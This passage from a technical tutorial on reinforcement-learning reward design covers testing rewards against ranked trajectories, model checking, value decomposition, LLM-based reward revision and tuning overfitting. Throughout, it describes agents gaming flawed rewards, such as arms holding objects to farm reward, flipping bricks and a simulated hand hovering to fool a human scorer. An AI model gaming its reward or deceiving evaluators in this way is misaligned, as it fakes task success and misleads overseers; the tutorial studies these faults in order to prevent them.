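In the repaired reward, leaving the object alone earns 0, delivering it at step 50 earns 60 and dropping it earns −5. If the robot delivers the object with probability p and otherwise drops it, trying earns the same on average as leaving it alone when 60p − 5(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/65, or about 7.7%. So although the reward passed the ranking test, it gives the same total for dropping twelve objects for every one delivered as for leaving them all alone. If the owner would rather leave the objects alone than lose more than one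 in 20, the break-even p should be 0.95, which requires a drop penalty of 1,150. A penalty that large would have to be phased in during training.

The answer also depends on which safe alternative the designer compares delivery with. An arm that can hold the object safely to the end earns 25, so attempting delivery is better only if it succeeds more than about 46% of the time. This is the earlier hold-or-finish calculation with a penalty for failure added.

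The two driving rewards that gave parking a higher return than crashing had indifference points of 0.96 and 0.83. The routes were only about 40 and 20 metres long, so Knox and colleagues converted these points to roughly 1.02 km and 0.11 km of driving per collision. Even under the stricter reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States would score as well as a parked car.

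The paper's appendix gives the wrong crash return for the stricter reward. The printed value, −515.71, omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, which is consistent with the published indifference point of 0.96, so the conclusion still holds.

Short episodes can make a robot arm's failure rate look acceptable. An arm that handles 600 objects an hour with a 95% success rate fails 30 times an hour, so it helps to set the failure tolerance per hour or per thousand objects.

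Risk also matters when a reward gives credit for partial progress. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A reward proportional to distance scores them equally, but most passengers would prefer the second. Likewise, an arm that always carries the object halfway can earn as much progress reward as one that delivers half of the objects and leaves the rest where they were.

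### Checking what each term measures

The calculations above assume that the program measures holding and success correctly. Popov and colleagues counted a brick as grasped at a height of 3 cm, which they wrote "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

Whether that is true depends on which point of the brick the program tracks. Tracking the bottom face let the agent flip the brick instead of lifting it. A designer can check for this fault by calculating the measured height in every position where the object can rest without being held. The table gives these heights for an invented block 6 cm long, 3 cm wide and 4 cm tall.

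| Resting position | Middle of the bottom face | Centre of the block | Lowest corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right way up | 0 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| Upside down | 4 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| On its side | 1.5 cm | 1.5 cm | 0 cm |
| On end | 3 cm | 3 cm | 0 cm |

With a threshold of 3 cm, the first measurement falsely indicates a grasp when the block is upside down or on end. Using the height of the centre fixes only the upside-down case. The height of the lowest corner is the safest choice because it stays at zero in all four positions, but it would still falsely indicate a grasp if the block were lying on top of another one. A separate grasp check would cover that case.

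Krakovna and colleagues suggest describing the finished stack more fully. The brick's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top of the other brick. They point out that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. Designers often leave one out because they never thought of it.

Contact readings need similar tests. If a flag responds to any force on the fingertips, pressing the hand against the table will switch it on. The designer can check the flag with the hand pressing on the table, touching the object with one finger, and closed on nothing. People can also misjudge a grasp by eye. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made the person scoring it believe it had grasped the object. A second camera angle would probably have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

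Mistakes in units can change a term's size by a factor of a hundred or more. Nouri and colleagues' lifting reward takes the height in metres. If another program supplied centimetres, a lift of 10 cm would earn 5,000 instead of 50. The damage weight in the CARLA reward may reflect such a mistake. With damage on a scale from 0 to 1, destroying the car subtracts only as much reward as 0.02 mm of progress adds, so the weight seems meant for a much larger unit. Printing each term's total for every trajectory in the list is a simple precaution, since a term with the wrong unit will usually stand out.

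### Searching every path through a simplified model

A handwritten list covers only a few of the possible trajectories. In model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and tests whether a given statement is true in all of them. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) applied model checking to a reward before training.

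The reward is an automaton, a state machine much like the reward machines used for grasping. In normal driving, separate scores for safety, progress and comfort all rise steadily. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton enters a state in which the safety score falls and the other two stop rising. One test checks whether the weighted total is always zero or below in that state, which would mean that progress can never make up for danger.

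According to Gu, these tests exposed wrong weights, including some that let the accumulated progress reward exceed the penalty for unsafe driving. The tests took less than 20 seconds, and Gu also used the results to set the weights of an ordinary reward function.

The example automaton also mishandles collisions when the safety score is negative. A collision divides the score by a large number, such as 100, which lowers a score of 50 to 0.5 but raises a score of −50 to −0.5. A car that had already been driving dangerously would therefore gain by crashing. A designer could catch this by checking whether a collision ever raises the safety score. Gu notes that the collision rule is unnecessary if a separate safety controller already prevents all collisions.

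Gu also checked the sensors. In 100 simulations with coarse rounding and long gaps between readings, the car sometimes came too close to an obstacle, even under a controller designed to keep it safe. With finer rounding and shorter gaps, it never did. A slow contact sensor on a robot arm could similarly miss a brief slip between readings.

A designer can apply the same idea to the arm by reducing the task to a few states, such as near the object, holding it and finished, and having a program find the path with the highest return. For the first version of the reward, with the same times for reaching and grasping, the best path is to hold the object until the last step and then place it. This path, which was not in the table, earns 25.7.

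More detailed models quickly become too large to search completely, and Gu's experiment covered a single intersection. The search can also find only events that the model allows, so if the arm's model does not let the object slide, the program can't find the knock.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

When a list has many trajectories, a single score makes it easier to compare versions of a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking with the ranking by return:

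coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. The person does not have to rank every pair.

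The seven trajectories in the first table form 21 pairs, of which three have no obvious order. The first version of the reward orders 12 of the other 18 correctly and 6 incorrectly, so its coefficient is (12 − 6)/18, or 0.33. The second version orders 13 correctly and scores 0.44, and the repaired version scores 1. With γ = 0.95, the repaired version's coefficient falls to 0.78 because the drop then has a higher return than two trajectories that should rank above it.

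The second version scores higher than the first even though its highest return goes to the knock. The coefficient weights every pair equally, but a learning algorithm looks for the highest return. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats equal weighting as an advantage because the score covers all trajectories, not only the best ones. That is useful for comparing rewards, since a learner behaves poorly before it behaves well. But before training, the designer should also check which trajectory has the highest return.

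The list can include gambles as well as single trajectories. In one example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, though a person would probably prefer to park. One of the six pairs is therefore in the wrong order, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

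Adding potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of starting states. Otherwise, different starting potentials could reverse their ranking. The proof covers tasks without a time limit, so in episodes with a time limit the final potential must also be zero.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show clearly different behaviours. In their test task, a grid of 16 squares where an agent looks for food and water, scores from 12 trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200. A robot arm can fail in many more ways, so 12 trajectories may not be enough.

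### Does the score help designers?

In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for the grid task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. But the "expert" ranking came from the same measure that the researchers used to judge the agents, so the coefficients may have been more informative than ones based on a real expert's opinion. The study also did not count the time needed to produce a ranking.

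Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. They worked from a person's choices between pairs of video clips. All 11 could see the return of each clip, but only six could also see the coefficient.

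Agents trained with those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The mean and standard error for the group of five imply that one participant's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. The participants who saw the score reported about 30% less mental workload but still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 in the other group.

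Because manual tuning took so much effort, the researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with the learned rewards landed on the pad in 70% of tests, compared with 100% for agents trained with the task's standard reward. On a simulated two-joint arm, their average final return was −23.3, compared with −3.5 for agents trained directly on the true reward. Learning from a person's rankings can replace some manual tuning, but the resulting reward may be much worse than a good handwritten one.

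A learned reward needs testing on behaviour that was not in its training data. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) describes a test set of 250 robot episodes across five tasks, which people scored with partial credit. The episodes came from two policies that had supplied none of the training data. The researchers used the set to compare reward models because training a robot with each one was impractical.

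They ranked episodes by average reward per step, which can hide the hovering problem when success ends an episode early. If success in the first version of the example gave a reward of 5 instead of 1, placing at step 50 would average about 0.30 per step and holding 0.25, which correctly ranks placing higher. But the robot learns from total reward, which would be 15 for placing and 25 for holding.

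### Behaviours nobody thought to list

The repaired reward gets all 18 pairs right, but it still has a loophole. The arm could knock the object into the goal at step 20, follow it, grasp it at step 30, lift it out, and carry it back in by step 40. This earns 65 (2 for being near the object, 3 for holding it and 60 for success), more than the 60 for careful placement, even though the fragile object takes the same blow that the repair was meant to prevent. A penalty for hard impacts would close this loophole, but someone would have to think of the loophole first.

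Several sources can make the list less dependent on the designer's imagination. Muslimani and colleagues took trajectories from agents partly trained with different rewards. A designer can also reuse recordings from earlier projects, or ask a colleague to steer the arm by remote control and collect as much reward as possible without doing the task. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of agents exploiting a badly specified task, many of which suggest something to try. They also warn that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a list based on old runs may not be enough for a new algorithm.

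A good ranking also doesn't mean the robot can learn from the reward. Suppose the designer removes the near-object and holding terms from the repaired version, leaving only the success reward and the drop penalty. Three pairs then tie and the other 15 are in the right order, so the coefficient is still 0.91. But an untrained arm would probably learn nothing useful from such a sparse reward.

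## Finding the term at fault and revising the reward

A robot can fail even when its composite reward passes every test on paper, and the designer then has to work out which term caused the failure. The return is a poor guide because it adds all the terms together, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

### What to record during training

Suppose the arm from the ranking example trains with the first version of its reward, which gives 0.1 per step near the object, 0.3 per step while holding it, and 1 for success. Success ends the episode. The table shows an invented log from three points in training. Early on, the arm always stays beside the object. Midway, it places the object at step 50 in 40% of test episodes and stays beside it in the rest. By the end, it places the object in 5% of episodes, and in the other 95% it holds the object until time runs out.

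| Average per test episode | Early | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-object term | 9.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Holding term | 0 | 3.6 | 23.25 |
| Success term | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Return | 9.0 | 9.8 | 24.3 |
| Episodes with a grasp | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Episodes with success | 0% | 40% | 5% |

The success row shows that the midway policy was far better than the last one, but a designer who looked only at the return row would keep the last policy because the return rises throughout. The extra return came from the term in the holding row.

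A useful log therefore includes each term's contribution, the furthest stage reached, the success measure and some videos. Each contribution should be logged after multiplying by the term's weight, since that product is what the learner receives. For a gated term, the log should also show how often the gate was open. Otherwise a zero could mean a closed gate or a robot that does badly while the gate is open.

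*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated methods for revising rewards. It pauses each training run at up to 20 points to record the return, the benchmark's own reward and a separate score for the task. For methods that judge videos, it shows a model 20 evenly spaced frames per episode. In a 500-step episode, that is one frame every 25 steps, so a brief drop or knock can easily fall between two frames.

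The stage record matters because a failure often becomes visible long after its cause. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave AI agents different kinds of feedback while they revised robot policies. In a tool-hanging task, an agent that received feedback only on whole episodes repeatedly attributed failures to the final reaching movement, and its revised policy succeeded in 7% of new tests. Feedback on each skill made it easier to trace a failure to an earlier decision. In a syringe-packing task, where the final position of the syringe makes the mistake obvious, whole-episode feedback was enough for 90% success.

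### Matching symptoms to causes

The table lists common patterns in a log. Each pattern has more than one possible cause, so the last column lists what to check before changing the reward.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises, but success stays flat or falls | The robot collects a stage term or shaping term instead of finishing | Which term rose, and what the robot does in the videos |
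| Return and success both stay low | The robot rarely finds a reward, or the reward hardly changes when it improves | Whether any stage term ever rises above zero |
| Penalties shrink, and so does movement | The penalties outweigh what a beginner can earn | The success rate at which trying beats standing still |
| One stage's term nears its maximum while the next stays at zero | A bad handover state, a strict gate or an unrewarded gap | Videos of the handover, and how often the next gate opens |
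| Episodes get shorter without more successes | Failing early avoids later penalties | What ends each episode |
| A term jumps up and down within an episode | The robot is close to a stage threshold | The stage number at every step |
| Success is high, but the videos look wrong | The reward ignores the method, or the success measure is too loose | Which unwanted outcomes no term measures |
| A term hardly changes during training | The term is redundant, tiny or already at its maximum | Its units, and its size next to the other terms |
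| Results differ widely between seeds | Learning depends on lucky early discoveries | More seeds, before changing any term |

The first two rows call for nearly opposite remedies. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which describes a model that computes a robot's reward from video, distinguishes them by comparing a reward model's judgement of success with true success. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mainly rated failed attempts as successful, because the robots had learned behaviour that raised the predicted progress. The SOLE-R1 model usually identified failure, but sometimes gave rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. A stricter term may reduce false success, but it would make flat or noisy rewards even harder to learn from.

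According to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), more capable agents often earn more of a flawed reward while doing worse at the true goal, and their performance on that goal can drop abruptly once they pass some level of ability. The designer should therefore check the success measure again after moving to a larger network or a longer training run, even if earlier logs showed no problem.

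### One value estimate for each term

A log of rewards shows what the robot earned, but not which term made it choose an action. MacGlashan and colleagues, who traced their walking robot's inaction to its falling penalty, did so with value decomposition. The learner makes a separate estimate for each term of the return that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The total is the weighted sum of these estimates:

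Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

Here wᵢ is the weight of term i and Qᵢ is its value estimate. The policy is still trained to maximize the total, so splitting the value by term adds information without changing the goal.

Suppose the arm from the end of the invented log has the object at the goal with 50 steps left. Without discounting, keeping its fingers closed has a value of 15 from the holding term and 0 from the success term, while opening them has 0 from holding and 1 from success. Keeping them closed has the higher total value, and the split shows that the holding term is responsible.

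The researchers also define a term's influence, which measures how much the policy's next update would change without that term:

influence of term i = λ × |∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ|

∇Q describes how steeply, and in which direction, the total value rises as the action changes. Q₋ᵢ is the total without term i, and λ is the step size. Because the total is a sum, the difference ∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ is the weighted slope of the term's value, wᵢ∇Qᵢ. Each term's share is its influence divided by the sum of all the influences.

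For example, suppose an action has two parts, and the weighted slopes are (0.6, 0.8) for progress, (−3, 4) for effort and (0, 0) for staying upright. Their lengths are 1, 5 and 0, so effort has 83% of the influence and progress 17%. The upright term has none, even if its value is 40, because its expected reward is the same whichever action the robot takes. Influence also has no sign, so two terms with slopes of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) each have a high influence even though they cancel out in the update.

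MacGlashan and colleagues averaged these shares over 10 training runs of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task. The landing reward had little influence at first because the agent had not yet landed. The crash penalty's influence started high and then fell. The shaping terms for position, angle and velocity stayed influential throughout, which the researchers saw as a possible over-reliance on shaping. Several other terms never had much influence, so they may be unnecessary or too weak.

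A large influence does not prove that a shaping term is harmful, but a correct potential-based term has no influence once the value estimates are accurate. It adds the same total whatever the robot does next, so its value has no slope with respect to the action. If a supposedly potential-based term is still influential late in training, its formula may omit γ or leave a final potential in the return, or the value estimates may be wrong.

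Comparing a term's predicted value with what the robot then earns from it can reveal a different fault. In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, while the actual return changed. The simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and nothing the agent observed changed during the wait. The predictions improved markedly after the researchers added an input for the time since the spacecraft stopped moving. A designer who saw only poor landings might have raised the landing reward, which would not have supplied the missing input.

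Separate estimates are harder to learn than a single total. A simple version of the method did significantly worse than the ordinary algorithm across eight tasks, and closing the gap took two changes to the training procedure. The method is better suited to algorithms that estimate the value of each action, because the estimates are less closely tied to the robot's decisions in algorithms that update the policy from observed returns.

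The main limit is that the estimates describe only the current policy. Changing a weight immediately gives new totals for that policy, but they don't show what the robot would do after retraining. In the example, raising the success reward from 1 to 20 gives totals of 15 for closed fingers and 20 for open ones, which suggests the arm would now let go. But a retrained arm could earn more by holding on for 49 steps and letting go on the last, for a total of 14.7 + 20 = 34.7. The estimates don't include this option because the old policy never lets go.

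### Letting a language model revise the reward

Some systems give these logs to a language model and let it rewrite the reward. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, first gives the model a task description and the simulator's source code. The model writes several reward functions, and the system trains a policy with each and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. The model then receives a summary of how that reward's terms changed during training and revises the code, and the cycle repeats. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one such round for a simulated arm that presses a button. The best of the eight rewards produced a policy with 89% success, and the worst produced one with 0%.

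Term statistics can look the same for very different behaviours, so Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent also judges videos. A model splits the instruction into stages, scores each stage in the video as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score. It uses those explanations to revise the description of a stage and then the reward code.

The researchers tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, with three seeds each. Success means passing the benchmark's own test, and alignment measures how well the behaviour follows the instruction.

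| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, judging videos improved how the robot moved but not how often it succeeded. In the package task, for example, the humanoid delivered the box every time within two rounds of revision, but it pushed the box with its torso, and its alignment was only 0.30. The model gave the hand-contact stage a score of 0.5, citing weak contact rewards of 0.14 and 0.25 at two steps. Its diagnosis was that the reward for forward motion had outweighed the contact reward. After a change so that forward motion earned a reward only with contact from both hands, and further rounds of revision, alignment reached 0.68, compared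 with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the handwritten reward.

The researchers then added the system's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and the charger task in which an early policy had hovered. Average alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.35 when training continued from the best earlier policy, and to 0.82 when the model was also given the videos. Splitting the task into stages barely increased alignment but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0. Success fell to 0.20 when the system tried one candidate reward per round instead of eight, so its performance depends heavily on trying several candidates in each round.

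The alignment scores also came from a model, GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy. GPT-5 judged the videos used for revision. If both models miss the same faults, the scores favour the system that revised its rewards using GPT-5's judgements. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a different model's completion ratings deviated from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the best policies, almost twice as much as for weaker ones. People's ratings deviated by about 0.23 at every level of policy performance. The model was therefore least reliable for the best policies, where the remaining differences were small.

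Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, give the model much less freedom. It first writes a program that lists the stages and the conditions for completing each one. A controller that plans movements ahead then tries to carry out the program in simulation. The system accepts the program only if at least one attempt passes a separate success test and no attempt finishes the program without passing it. From then on, the stages and conditions stay fixed. The model can change only the weights within a stage and the settings that limit how far the robot may depart from movements it learned from the controller. The score for stage k is

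Sₖ = 1 − (sum of weight × cost) / (sum of weights)

where each cost measures how far the robot is from meeting one condition. The reward pays for beating the best score so far in the current stage, for moving to the next stage, and for true success. It subtracts for false completions and large actions. Changing a weight can therefore shift the robot's attention within a stage, but it can't redefine what completing the stage means.

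The full system succeeded in 82% of tests over nine tasks, compared with 13% for Eureka. But the robot first learned from the controller's demonstrations, which Eureka did not use. Without the demonstrations, the same kind of reward produced no successes. The robots often met an orientation condition while moving away from the target position, even though Wang and colleagues had limited the size of every term. With the demonstrations and a sparse reward, the robot succeeded in 36% of tests, so the staged reward helped a robot that already had some skill.

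### How repeated tuning overfits the reward

Each revision selects a reward that works with one learning algorithm and one group of settings, so the reward may overfit to that combination and fail with others. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) with Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water grid task that Muslimani and colleagues later used.

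The food is in one corner of the grid and the water in another, with walls blocking some of the paths. In an episode of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

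Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards, 10 times in each setting, ranked the rewards by the true score over all of training, and compared the rankings from different settings. To compare algorithms, they used 107 rewards that people had written. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
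|---|---|
| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C, two related algorithms | 0.25 |
| Five other pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A reward's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. Averaged over 1,000 further runs, one reward kept the agent fed for about 24% of all training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 3% with 0.99. Some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise, since most averages cover only 10 runs. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best, so the rows that vary it do not measure overfitting alone.

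The researchers then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings within an hour. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of participants shaped their reward. In Muslimani and colleagues' later Lunar Lander study, 10 of 11 practitioners also chose dense rewards.

In the Hungry-Thirsty study, 83% of the final rewards encoded the task correctly when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did so for every layout. Most participants had set rewards by rating how good each situation was, without adding up the rewards over time. One gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither.

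Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Walking there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, eating for about ten steps until thirst returns earns 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The whole trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. The agent would earn more by staying at the water and drinking, which earns 0.3 per step, even though the participant's reward ranks the four situations sensibly.

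Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The study counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward of theirs beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The required margin was only 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, so the figure includes mild cases as well as severe ones. For example, one participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

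Automated revision may overfit too. In the tests for *SUN*, Eureka's average success fell from 18% in its best training round to 13% in the final evaluation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to reward overfitting. But a drop can also happen without overfitting, because choosing the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones. If eight rewards each had a true success rate of 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs, the best of eight single runs would average about 74%. A second run of the winning reward would average about 60%.

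### What automated revision adds

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the broadest recent test of these methods. It compares six published systems under the same conditions and tests 30 of their design choices, some of them new, on nine tasks. Only four choices clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the training checkpoint with the highest return under that reward
- summarising the feedback
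- using task success to choose between rewards
- showing the model its last four exchanges

Giving the model separate feedback on each term was not one of the four. The log may still be useful to a person, since the test measured only whether adding it to a model's instructions raised the final score. The paper suggests that later rounds mainly adjust weights, so the models may have made little use of the details. The first choice also depends on a sound reward. In the invented log above, the checkpoint with the highest return succeeds in only 5% of episodes.

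The study also compared revising rewards with trying more of them at once. On seven of ten tabletop tasks, testing a total of 16 candidate rewards in one round or over several made no difference. On three of the harder tasks, including pick-and-place, a single round without feedback did worst. Revision therefore seems most useful when the first batch of rewards fails to solve the task.

Better scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour. Two of the researchers rated videos from the systems, including 67 humanoid policies for walking or crawling. Nine of these policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a person's arm even though it pressed with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are few, but the force measurement doesn't depend on their judgement.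 Because video can't reveal quantities like force, a log should include them.

### A routine for revising a reward

The following routine limits the risk of fixing one fault by creating another:

1. Keep the success measure fixed, and save the current reward with its log. If the success measure itself is wrong, correct it first and retest the old policies.
2. Find the earliest stage that fails. Write down which term seems to cause the failure and how the log should change if that is true.
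3. Change one term. If a new gate makes sense only with a new weight, treat the two as one change.
4. Add the unwanted behaviour to the list of ranked trajectories, and recalculate all the returns before training.
5. Train the old and new versions with the same set of several seeds, then retrain the winner with new ones.
6. Repeat the comparison with a second algorithm and with starting positions that played no part in the tuning.
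7. Keep the old version unless the new one clearly does better.

The fourth step needs difficult examples. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried checking that each new reward scored a competent policy higher than a random one, but dropped the check because it rejected none of about 600 rewards. Near misses, such as an arm that holds the object above the goal or knocks it in, are more revealing.

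Three seeds are often too few to tell whether a revised reward improved the success rate. The success rates of Nouri and colleagues' single policies had a standard deviation of 0.253 across seeds. With that much variation and three seeds per version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.21, so a gain of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. With 15 seeds per version, the standard error is about 0.09, which is still almost as large as the gain. That many runs may be impractical on a real robot, and the designer may be able to detect only large improvements.

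The second algorithm may also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. If it gets a lower return and less success than the first, it may need different settings, or the reward may be too hard for it to learn from. If it gets a higher return with less success, it has found a behaviour that the reward wrongly favours, which belongs on the list of trajectories for the next revision.
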